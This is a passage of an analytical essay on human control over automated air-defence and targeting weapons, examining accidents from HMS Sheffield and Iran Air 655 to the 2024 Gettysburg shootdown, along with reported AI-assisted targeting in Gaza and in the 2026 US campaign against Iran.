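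Bode and Watts then studied four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft, to see what the operators had been able to do. They conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in two senses. In some engagements, the operator has neither the time nor the understanding to judge the machine's choice. And over the decades, each upgrade has moved a little more of the work to the computer, so control has come to mean less. Operators who once tracked and aimed now mostly supervise, so they have either too little to do to stay alert or too much to take in when something goes wrong. Bode and Watts cite an American law that requires an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force. Hawley argued that in practice, having a person at the console was enough to satisfy it.

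They believe states have come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly agreeing to it. They want a treaty requiring operators to understand how the system selects targets, to understand the situation around them, and to be able to question the machine's choice.

Response time is a weaker measure of human control than they suggest, because a faster system can leave people more time to decide. If a missile is 33 seconds away and the system needs six, a crew that approves each shot may have more than 20 seconds to think. A system that needed 20 seconds would score better on this measure but leave the crew less time. The six seconds matter much more when the operator has only a veto, because the gun may fire as soon as it is ready and the operator has to stop it before then. A designer could give the operator more time by making the system hold fire until the last moment when a shot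 would still work, but that gives up the chance of a second shot, as in the earlier calculation.

Bode and Watts also argue that approval turns into a veto when the machine works fast enough. The two still have opposite results if the operator does nothing, since a weapon that needs approval does not fire and one subject to a veto does. Their point holds better for the quality of the decision, because an operator who approves everything the computer suggests adds no more judgement than one who never uses a veto.

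At least one of the upgrades they describe, however, gave the operator a better basis for judging. A newer version of the French Crotale missile system gives the crew an infrared camera, and its maker says an operator can use it to tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which radar alone can't do.

### The defenders' reply

The usual reply is that these weapons shoot at objects in a limited area and have a good record. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, accepted much of this in 2020, writing that Phalanx and Iron Dome work within tight limits, target munitions rather than people and allow a human override. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, makes a broader case in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He argues that American forces have used weapons with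 autonomous functions for eight decades and found them "effective, reliable, and safe". Designers restrict them to particular classes of target, and Aegis and Patriot can quickly return to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby.

The claim that these defences fire at objects rather than people is true of some targets but not others. Iron Dome mostly intercepts rockets, and Trophy intercepts grenades and missiles. But the current Phalanx can also engage helicopters and small boats, according to the US Navy. Patriot and Aegis can shoot down crewed aircraft, and the exporter of one Russian naval gun in the catalogue advertises its use against troops on the shore. A crew can limit such a weapon to missiles, but the claim is then true only because of how the crew has chosen to use it.

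Limits on area are also more effective in some places than in others. Work describes an American mine called CAPTOR, which sat in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. There was little it could mistake for a target, because it ignored surface ships, there was no civilian traffic at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. A destroyer's guns may reach only a few kilometres, but the ship carries them into areas full of airliners, merchant vessels and friendly jets.

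The record of few errors is hard to assess because nobody publishes a suitable denominator. Years in service are a poor choice because the hundreds of Phalanx guns sold around the world have spent nearly all that time with no missile to shoot at. Engagements would be better, but there have been few. Even if all 51 of Carney's engagements were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level. People also took part in those decisions, so the result doesn't show that automatic fire is reliable. Patriot's record looks much worse over a short period, because two of its 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq hit friendly aircraft. Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so their study can show how supervision fails but not how often.

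Caution about where to use these weapons may also explain part of the good record. Work describes LOCAAS, an American munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy whatever matched its library of targets. It worked in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared it would hit the wrong things. This supports his claim that the department has been careful. But such caution also means that the record comes mostly from easy settings, so it is weak evidence for using similar weapons in harder ones.

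Much of the remaining disagreement is about when a person has to exercise judgement. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College Press, urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Bode and Watts reply in effect that careful design and tight limits can't make up for an operator who doesn't understand a particular shot. Deveraux's approach suits a close-in gun on the open sea, where people can foresee nearly everything that will fly at the ship fast and low. It suits a Patriot battery beneath friendly aircraft much less well, because the crew is likely to face a situation that the people who wrote the rules didn't expect, and has to notice when that happens.

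Hawley, who wrote CNAS's *Patriot Wars* after more than 35 years with the system, is less optimistic than he once was that crews can do this safely. He thinks the technology may be easier to fix than the people and organisations in charge of it.

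## What accident investigations show about time and error

Hawley based much of his view on Patriot's two accidents in 2003. Inquiries into accidents like these can often compare what the equipment recorded with what the crew remembered, which trials and interviews seldom allow. They can establish how much time the crew had, what the machine reported and how people responded. Whether more time or more automation would have prevented the loss is a matter of judgement, and investigators sometimes disagree.

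### Two ships that did not fire

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine jet hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield with an Exocet missile, killing 20 of the crew. The Exocet is a sea-skimmer, much like the slow missile in the earlier calculation, and takes two to three minutes to arrive when fired from 40 or 50 km away.

Another ship, HMS Glasgow, had already detected the aircraft and broadcast a warning. The Royal Navy's board of inquiry, whose full findings became public only in 2017, found that Sheffield's anti-air warfare officer was having coffee in the wardroom and that his assistant had also left the operations room. The officer who remained did not react to Glasgow's warning. When the anti-air warfare officer returned, he did not believe the ship was within the attackers' range. A satellite transmission had also blocked the receiver that might have picked up the aircraft's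 radar. Nobody launched a decoy or shot at the missile, and the officers who saw it coming from the bridge were too transfixed to warn the rest of the ship.

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet approached the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, and the ship's own radar tracked it for about ten minutes. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and its aircraft often flew past American ships on their way to attack Iranian shipping. The crew expected this one to do the same. Instead, the jet fired two Exocet missiles at the ship, apparently in error, and killed 37 sailors. The Navy's inquiry found that the crew had radioed the jet twice but had not used any weapons or decoys. Stark's Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, was in standby, and the ship would probably have had to turn to give it a clear shot.

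Extra minutes probably wouldn't have helped HMS Sheffield or USS Stark much, because neither crew used the minutes it had. Automation might have helped more, since an automatic gun keeps searching when an officer has left the room or doesn't believe a warning. But Sheffield had no such gun, and Stark's crew could have switched theirs to automatic in seconds if they had thought the jet was dangerous. Leaving it in automatic permanently would have endangered the many friendly and neutral aircraft over the Gulf.

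### Vincennes and Iran Air 655

After the attack on Stark, the United States revised its rules of engagement in the Gulf to stress that captains did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists the Stark attack among the reasons for the captain's decision.

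Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could check the crew's testimony against the ship's data tapes. The tapes show that Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when its radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away, just after take-off from an airfield that fighters also used. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the captain was turning hard at 30 knots so that the other could fire, which threw books and loose equipment around the combat centre.

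The amount of time the crew had depends on when the count starts. The missiles hit 7 minutes and 8 seconds after the first detection. Captain Will Rogers first heard of a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, once the aircraft was within about ten miles. The first report that the aircraft was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision.

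When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft transmitting an ordinary civilian transponder code and climbing steadily, reaching 13,500 feet when the missiles hit.

The F-14 label came from the equipment that queried transponders. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the equipment kept querying the area over the airfield after the airliner had moved on, because the query zone had to be moved by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The inquiry's best explanation is that a military aircraft on the ground answered with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator announced an F-14, a colleague put that label on the large screens, and nearly everyone in the room accepted it.

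The supposed descent is harder to explain. A petty officer called out falling altitudes whenever he could get on the ship's internal voice circuit, and was yelling by the end, even though his own console showed the aircraft climbing. He may have read out the distance, which was falling, and others may have heard it as altitude. Two Navy medical officers suggested that he had unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the read-out in front of him.

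Memory proved unreliable as well. One supervisor recalled the aircraft being at 7,800 feet just before the missiles struck, but according to the tapes it was at that height 33 seconds after they struck, as it fell. Crews' estimates of seconds and distances, including those from the Red Sea, therefore warrant some caution unless they have been checked against recordings.

Rogers gave himself extra time. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he held off at that range because nobody had detected any radar signals from it. Waiting until it was about ten miles away gained him around a minute and a half. The false reports of a descent reached him during that time, so he ended up with worse information than he had at the start.

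How much longer Rogers could safely have waited depends on what weapons the supposed fighter would have carried. According to the ship's intelligence briefing, an F-14 would have to come within two miles to drop bombs. At the airliner's speed, flying from ten miles to two would have taken about 75 seconds. But Rogers also believed that F-14s could carry Maverick missiles, which Iran had and could fire from 13 miles away. If he was right, an F-14 at ten miles would already have been close enough to attack the ship.

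The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, had much the same few minutes to decide but, unlike the captain of Vincennes, judged the aircraft harmless. He based this on its path, the lack of radar signals, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. His task was easier, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle. On Vincennes, someone had looked for the flight in the airline schedule and missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

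Investigators and reviewers disagreed about whether better use of Aegis would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis's data. Crist thought the false report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was. He argued that without the F-14 label the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and still approaching without answering warnings. The crew had put it in a similar category as soon as it flew out over the water from Iran, under a rule written beforehand.

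An automatic Aegis would have spared the airliner if its rules had let it fire only on descending contacts. If they had covered any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles, it would have destroyed the airliner a minute and a half sooner. Fogarty recommended more modest changes. He wanted to add an option to show altitude on the large screens and make the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested that the screens also show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

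The Navy was investigating itself, without the wreckage or the flight recorders, and its inquiry recommended no disciplinary action. But Fogarty's findings contradicted the first official account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had described an aircraft diving at over 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that the aircraft was slower, climbing and inside the corridor.

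Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that Vincennes had been in Iranian waters at the time. A long-range radar gives little extra warning of an aircraft that takes off close by, and Crowe wrote in his review that Aegis could not lengthen the captain's decision time so near an airfield. Rogers had little time to decide, partly because of the ship's position and partly because of the aircraft's speed.

### Patriot and the Tornado

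Unlike the Vincennes crew, who misread correct data, the Patriot crews in 2003 relied on incorrect computer output. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer misidentified a British Tornado descending towards its base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery queried the aircraft, got no reply and fired, killing both crew members.

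The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The crew followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

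Several checks that might have corrected the computer's error were missing. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

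The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, covering many types from around the world. The inquiry thought the Army should have based it on the threat from Iraq. Aircraft usually launch such missiles, and Iraq's air force did not fly in that war, so a track descending into a coalition base was very unlikely to be an attack. Neither the computer's criteria nor the crew's training reflected this.

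This is the clearest of these cases in which more time would have helped. The computer was already tracking the Tornado, and the aircraft's further movement would probably have corrected the computer's mistake. But waiting is easier to recommend in hindsight, because a real missile might have killed the crew while they waited. An automatic system would also have fired on the Tornado, possibly sooner.

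### A safety measure that contributed to the next accident

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to get a second look before each shot. Hawley writes in his CNAS report that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot unit's radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. A real one would have left very little time to respond. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked onto an American F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White,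 was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, as The Register (2004) reported, and he died instantly.

The standby rule was meant to keep a person in control of each launch, but under it an order to get ready worked as an order to fire. A separate button for approving the shot would have given the officer the pause he thought he had. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought that this was unfair, that the board was judging with hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

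Hawley traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. According to one of the contractor's engineers, the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would have been a target. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft, airliners and missiles mix. Hawley calls its logic "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and says the automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

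Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992, after Patriot's first use against Iraqi missiles had made the Army confident. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. It drilled them in set procedures instead of teaching them to question the computer's classification. After the 2003 accidents, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that nobody can reliably do this, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

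Hawley's warning carries more weight than most explanations of accidents because he wrote it eleven years before the Patriot accidents of 2003. A specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot that year. But he is a psychologist whose own field would supply the remedy, and he gives no count of the engagements in which such crews performed well. He still wants an automatic mode for large missile attacks, when people who check too much could be overwhelmed. The Army has since added a layer of oversight and taught trainees to query the computer, but similar mistakes still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

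### The tow plane and Yugiri's gun

The same kind of error occurred with a close-in gun when there was no threat. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, an American A-6 was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri when the ship's Phalanx gun shot down the aircraft. The gun had either locked onto the A-6 from the start or tracked the target and then followed the cable up to the aircraft. Both airmen ejected, and Yugiri's crew picked them up.

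Investigators concluded that an officer on Yugiri had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's reach. Nothing required the crew to hurry, and a short wait would have prevented the accident. More automation would not have helped unless the gun could also distinguish a tow plane from the target it was towing. Phalanx selects targets by their motion, and the two were moving together. Only the people running the exercise knew which one the gun was supposed to hit, and their only safeguard was to hold fire until the plane was out of reach.

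### Flight PS752 and the ten-second claim

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and was expecting retaliation. Within hours, an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International flight PS752, a Boeing 737, shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Three days later Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

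The final report from Iran's civil aviation authority, published in March 2021, contradicts this. In its timeline, roughly 45 seconds passed between detecting the aircraft and firing the first missile. Partway through, the operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. His procedures required him to hold fire unless he received an order, even if nobody answered. He fired about 20 seconds after trying to report the target, and fired a second missile about half a minute after the first. The ten seconds may describe only the last stage of his decision.

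The aircraft looked hostile because the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it with north, which left an error of more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. Time pressure doesn't explain this mistake either. With another minute, the crew would still have seen the wrong direction on their display, though the message might have got through. An automatic launcher would have used the same wrong bearings, but one that checked its own alignment, for instance against airliners on known routes, could have prevented the mistake.

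The Iranian authorities had hours to decide to close the civilian airspace, but they left it open even though they knew their air defences were on alert. Canada's forensic team criticised this in 2021, although it found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. Canada and Ukraine rejected the Iranian report as incomplete. Its timeline depends on information from the armed forces that fired the missiles, so the exact timing is uncertain. But those forces had a reason to make the time look short, which makes it more believable that the operator had well over ten seconds.

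### Gettysburg and the missing cease-fire order

American investigators were harsher about the cruiser Gettysburg. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the ship fired within about a minute on two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The investigation found that the ship had also targeted a third jet but had not fired, according to Marine Corps Times.

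The cruiser's crew believed they were shooting at Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The Houthis had just answered American air strikes with drones and missiles, sooner than the crew expected, so a real attack was quite likely. Published accounts don't give the time the captain had between noticing each jet and firing. He would have had seconds to respond to a cruise missile at short range, but the strike group had known about its own aircraft for hours.

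That knowledge did not reach him in a usable form. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment had been faulty for weeks, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. They had tagged the two jets as "unknown" and thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship's main radar had reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

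After the first shot, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The battle watch captain did not order anyone to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile left about a minute after the first, so an order after two minutes would have come too late for the second crew and could have helped only the third jet. TWZ reports that other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Everyone on the circuit could in principle stop the shooting, but the people in the combat centre first had to accept that they were firing at their own side.

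The Gettysburg investigation held the captain responsible and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", whereas the 1988 Vincennes inquiry had found that Rogers acted prudently. The verdicts differ partly because the inquiries used different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he used, including his crew's mistakes, while the Gettysburg investigation judged its captain by all the information available to him. The verdicts therefore don't show that the Gettysburg captain used his time worse than Rogers did.

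Better equipment would probably have helped more than extra seconds. The Navy found that the IFF fault also affected other ships, and it has spent over $55 million correcting Aegis's software. In its public summary, as quoted by Janes, the Navy puts more weight on people, blaming too little joint training, a failure to speak up on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the strike group. Gettysburg had operated with that group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Sailors who knew the carrier's routines might have doubted the displays, but a working transponder query would have identified the jets even to a crew that didn't know those routines.

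### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The most recent case still has no public explanation. On the morning of 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel began a war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six airmen survived. US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", but *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible.

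Central Command said then that it was investigating, and no findings appear to have come out since. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, still treated the claim that a single F/A-18 had shot down all three as uncorroborated. He was reporting a June interview in which Iranian pilots, who have an obvious interest in claiming credit, said that their own low-level raid on an American base had caused the confusion.

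The Kuwaiti attack on the F-15Es is not yet evidence for or against automation because, without the inquiry's findings, outsiders cannot tell how much time the pilot or gunner had, what his equipment showed, or whether the jets' transponders were on. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the normal procedure is to query an unknown aircraft and then identify it by eye. He also thought the jets had probably been hit from behind by heat-seeking missiles. If so, the attacker may have been close enough to identify them by eye. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, and Iranian aircraft were attacking, so the Kuwaitis had good reason to expect an enemy.

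### Comparing the accidents

| Case | Time available | What the equipment reported | What people did | Would more time or automation have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Sheffield, 1982 | Two to three minutes of missile flight, plus an earlier warning | Another ship detected the attackers; Sheffield's own receiver was blinded | Dismissed the warning | Time, little; an automatic gun or decoys, possibly |
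| USS Stark, 1987 | About ten minutes on radar | The jet's approach, correctly | Radioed it and left the gun in standby | Time, little; automatic fire, possibly, at some risk to other aircraft |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Seven minutes from detection, under four for the captain | A climbing aircraft, but also a stray military code | Believed in a diving fighter and fired | Time alone, doubtful; a clearer altitude display, probably |
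| Yugiri, 1996 | No threat and no deadline | The gun tracked the tow plane | Ordered fire too early | A short wait, yes; automatic fire, no |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | A missile, wrongly | Followed the rules and fired | Time, probably; automatic fire, no |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Very little, for a missile that did not exist | A false ballistic missile | Readied the launchers, which then fired | A separate approval to fire, probably |
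| PS752, 2020 | About 45 seconds | A real aircraft in the wrong direction | Fired without authority | Time, perhaps; an automatic alignment check, probably |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Not published; about a minute between the two shots | "Unknown" contacts, with identification faults | Fired on two friendly jets | Working identification, probably |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Shot down three friendly jets | Unknown |

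None of the mistaken shots with a published timeline came from a crew that really had only a few seconds. There was no missile in the F/A-18 accident, though a real one would have given the officer very little time. These accidents therefore don't show how well people would decide in the six-second window of the earlier calculation, but they are a reason not to use that window to excuse mistakes made over one or four minutes.

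These accidents also show how correcting one kind of error can encourage the other. Sailors died on the Stark after its crew held their fire, and under the rules that followed, captains were not to wait. After Vincennes, Fogarty wanted training exercises to include drones flying like airliners, so that crews would practise holding fire. Each accident makes one of the losses in the earlier inequality, $L_{\text{miss}}$ or $L_{\text{wrong}}$, more vivid to the people writing the next rules, although the chance of an attack may not have changed.

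Accident files are a poor guide to how often either error happens, because navies seldom hold a formal inquiry when a crew shoots down a real missile or correctly leaves an airliner alone. The US Department of Defense inquiry put commercial traffic over the Gulf at more than 1,000 flights a week. At that rate, about 59,000 flights crossed the area in the 59 weeks between the attacks on Stark and Iran Air 655, and American ships shot down one. Most of these flights never came near a warship. If one in a hundred did so in a way that looked threatening, crews would have made one fatal mistake in about 600 such encounters. The one-in-a-hundred figure is only a guess, and a different guess could easily make the error rate ten times higher or lower.

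The lack of data on successful engagements also makes it hard to identify causes. Several of the crews who fired wrongly had accepted a label from a computer or a colleague without checking it, which looks like automation bias, but crews who shoot down real missiles may do the same. If 19 out of 20 successful crews do, finding that behaviour in an accident does little to explain why the accident happened. To measure the danger, investigators would need to know how often unchecked labels are wrong and how often a check would have caught the error in time.

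Near misses usually leave even less of a record. Hawley heard several accounts of Patriot crews almost shooting down friendly aircraft in 1991, but nobody had to investigate because no aircraft was lost. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is well known partly because such stories rarely become public. In June 1988 an American warship's repeated challenges made a British airliner turn into the path of another civilian aircraft near Dubai. Nobody fired and the aircraft did not collide, so the incident ended with a formal protest and a letter of apology.

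Navies could fill part of this gap from recordings they already make. On the morning that Vincennes shot down the airliner, its crew also challenged an Iranian patrol aircraft, whose crew replied that they were on a search mission and would keep clear. The same inquiry reconstructed that exchange only because it happened a few minutes before the disaster. A random sample of such ordinary encounters would show how often crews misread a contact and then correct themselves, and how many seconds the correction takes.

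## Wartime records: when speed is chosen and when it is imposed

Most of the crews in those accidents believed that a missile or hostile aircraft was coming towards them. An attacker usually has no such deadline, because many of its targets are buildings that it could still strike a week later. Commanders and manufacturers nevertheless use much the same argument for speeding up attacks, so it matters whether the time pressure is imposed or chosen.

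### A weapon in flight, a moving target and a chosen tempo

Defenders who don't respond to an incoming weapon in time may be killed. Attackers also face a deadline when a target, such as a missile-launching truck, may move away, but if they are too late, they usually lose only a chance that may come back. Commanders can also create time pressure themselves by deciding to hit 1,000 targets in a day instead of 300.

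A simple model gives the price of checking a target that may leave. Suppose launchers stay in place for an average time $\tau$ and are equally likely to leave at any moment. Adding $r$ minutes of review then loses this share of the attacks that would have succeeded:

$$1 - e^{-r/\tau}.$$

If launchers stay in place for ten minutes on average, one more minute of review loses about 10% of the attacks that would have succeeded, and five more minutes lose 39%. Five more minutes lose only 4% of attacks on a convoy that parks for two hours on average, and none on a building. These figures are rough because they assume that targets leave at random, while real crews follow drills. Fewer attacks are also lost if a drone can follow the launcher and let the attacker strike it later.

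The hardest case is a launcher about to fire at a city, because the next missile may kill people if the force targeting the launcher waits. The argument for speed is nearly as strong here as it is for a ship under attack. But a wrong shot may do more harm, because the launcher has a crew and may be parked among houses.

Commanders can reply that they don't choose their tempo freely, because anything that can move starts moving once the first bombs fall. That is a good reason to hit as much as possible at once, but people can still have decided on each strike weeks earlier.

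### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a program called Lavender, which rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one stage marked up to 37,000 people. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on some of these targets before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

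The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and nobody has published recordings that would show how long they took. The two accounts conflict less about time than they seem to, because requiring an independent examination doesn't establish how long officers spent on it.

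If the officers' figures are right, 10% of the 37,000 people marked, or 3,700, were marked wrongly, and checking that the target was a man would clear only the women among them. Twenty seconds is also the time the fast missile left a ship's crew in the earlier calculation, but no missile was approaching these officers. According to Abraham, the army often waited for the men to go home and then bombed the house. The timing of the bomb could be urgent, because a man might leave again by morning, but officers could have checked whether he belonged to an armed group on any earlier day.

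### A thousand targets in a day

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 was much larger than anything in the planning trials. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, claimed more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, beginning on 28 February, according to Defense One (2026). The total had passed 5,500 by 11 March. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 11,000 for 28 March, and the 6 April edition gives more than 13,000.

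These totals, all the attacker's own count, imply roughly 460 targets a day up to 11 March, 320 a day until 28 March and 220 a day after that. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, said on 11 March that AI tools could turn work that used to take hours or days "into seconds". He wanted leaders to decide "faster than the enemy can react", and said people would always make the final decision to shoot. He didn't name any of the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Jewish World Review's *War games* quotes a CENTCOM spokesman as saying that the tools do not make targeting decisions. In May, Cooper's *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee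 on Armed Services* (2026) reported over 13,500 strikes in 38 days and didn't mention AI.

Public information about Maven's part comes mostly from the press. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven identifies possible targets and recommends weapons for them. Anthropic's Claude, a language model inside Maven, ranks the targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Citing the Washington Post, Military Times reports that Maven produced hundreds of sets of coordinates in the first 24 hours. According to Newsmax, the Pentagon and Palantir, which built Maven, declined to comment on its performance.

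None of this shows how many of the 1,000 targets American forces would have struck without Maven. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the opening attack "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. If so, staff had chosen many of the targets long before the first day, and Maven may have helped more with assigning weapons and aircraft than with finding targets.

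### How long each target could get

CENTCOM hasn't said how many people reviewed targets, but it is easy to work out how much time different numbers would allow. If $R$ reviewers are on duty round the clock, the force strikes $N$ targets a day and each target needs $k$ separate checks, the average time for one check is

$$\frac{86{,}400\,R}{N\,k}\ \text{seconds}.$$

The three checks in this table could be an analyst's, a lawyer's and a commander's.

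| Reviewers on duty | 1,000 targets a day, one check each | 1,000 a day, three checks each | 320 a day, three checks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 s | 29 s | 90 s |
| 20 | 29 min | 10 min | 30 min |
| 100 | 2.4 h | 48 min | 2.5 h |

The row for 20 reviewers is based on Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, which reports that in exercises 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had needed 2,000 people during the Iraq war. Nothing shows that CENTCOM used so few people against Iran, and keeping 20 on duty around the clock in 12-hour shifts would take at least 40 people.

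Even 20 reviewers handling 1,000 targets a day would have minutes for each one, so the rate alone doesn't prove that anyone rushed. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 1,000 in under six hours. A force that spends only 20 seconds on each target either has very few reviewers or has chosen not to use the time it has.

The table could also overstate the time available for each check. Reviewers spend time on candidates they reject, so if they turn down half, they have half as much time for each one. If one commander has to approve every strike, the top row applies however many analysts there are. An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. They might approve 900 obvious military sites in a minute each and spend hours on the rest, which would be sensible if they could tell which sites were obvious.

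The sum is of very little use for targets planned months ahead, because most of the review could have happened before the war. It fits better for targets that analysts found during the campaign, but CENTCOM hasn't published how many of those there were. The sum also doesn't measure whether the reviewers had correct information.

That seems to have been the problem in the worst known case. On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The building had once been inside the base's perimeter, but Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall separated the two by 2016.

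People briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings told CNN that CENTCOM had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence, which did not show the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it. As of 24 March they had no official explanation. Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame because they had supplied Maven with old data.

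The old data may not be the only cause, because software that processes outdated records faster also produces wrong coordinates faster. But if the preliminary findings are right, ten more minutes with the same file would have changed nothing, while ten minutes spent checking a recent satellite image or the school's website might have saved the children. The target didn't require haste either, since the base couldn't move and the wall had been there for about ten years.

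*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the American military's early use of AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI, though the rise could have other causes, such as a change in where or how often American forces attacked.

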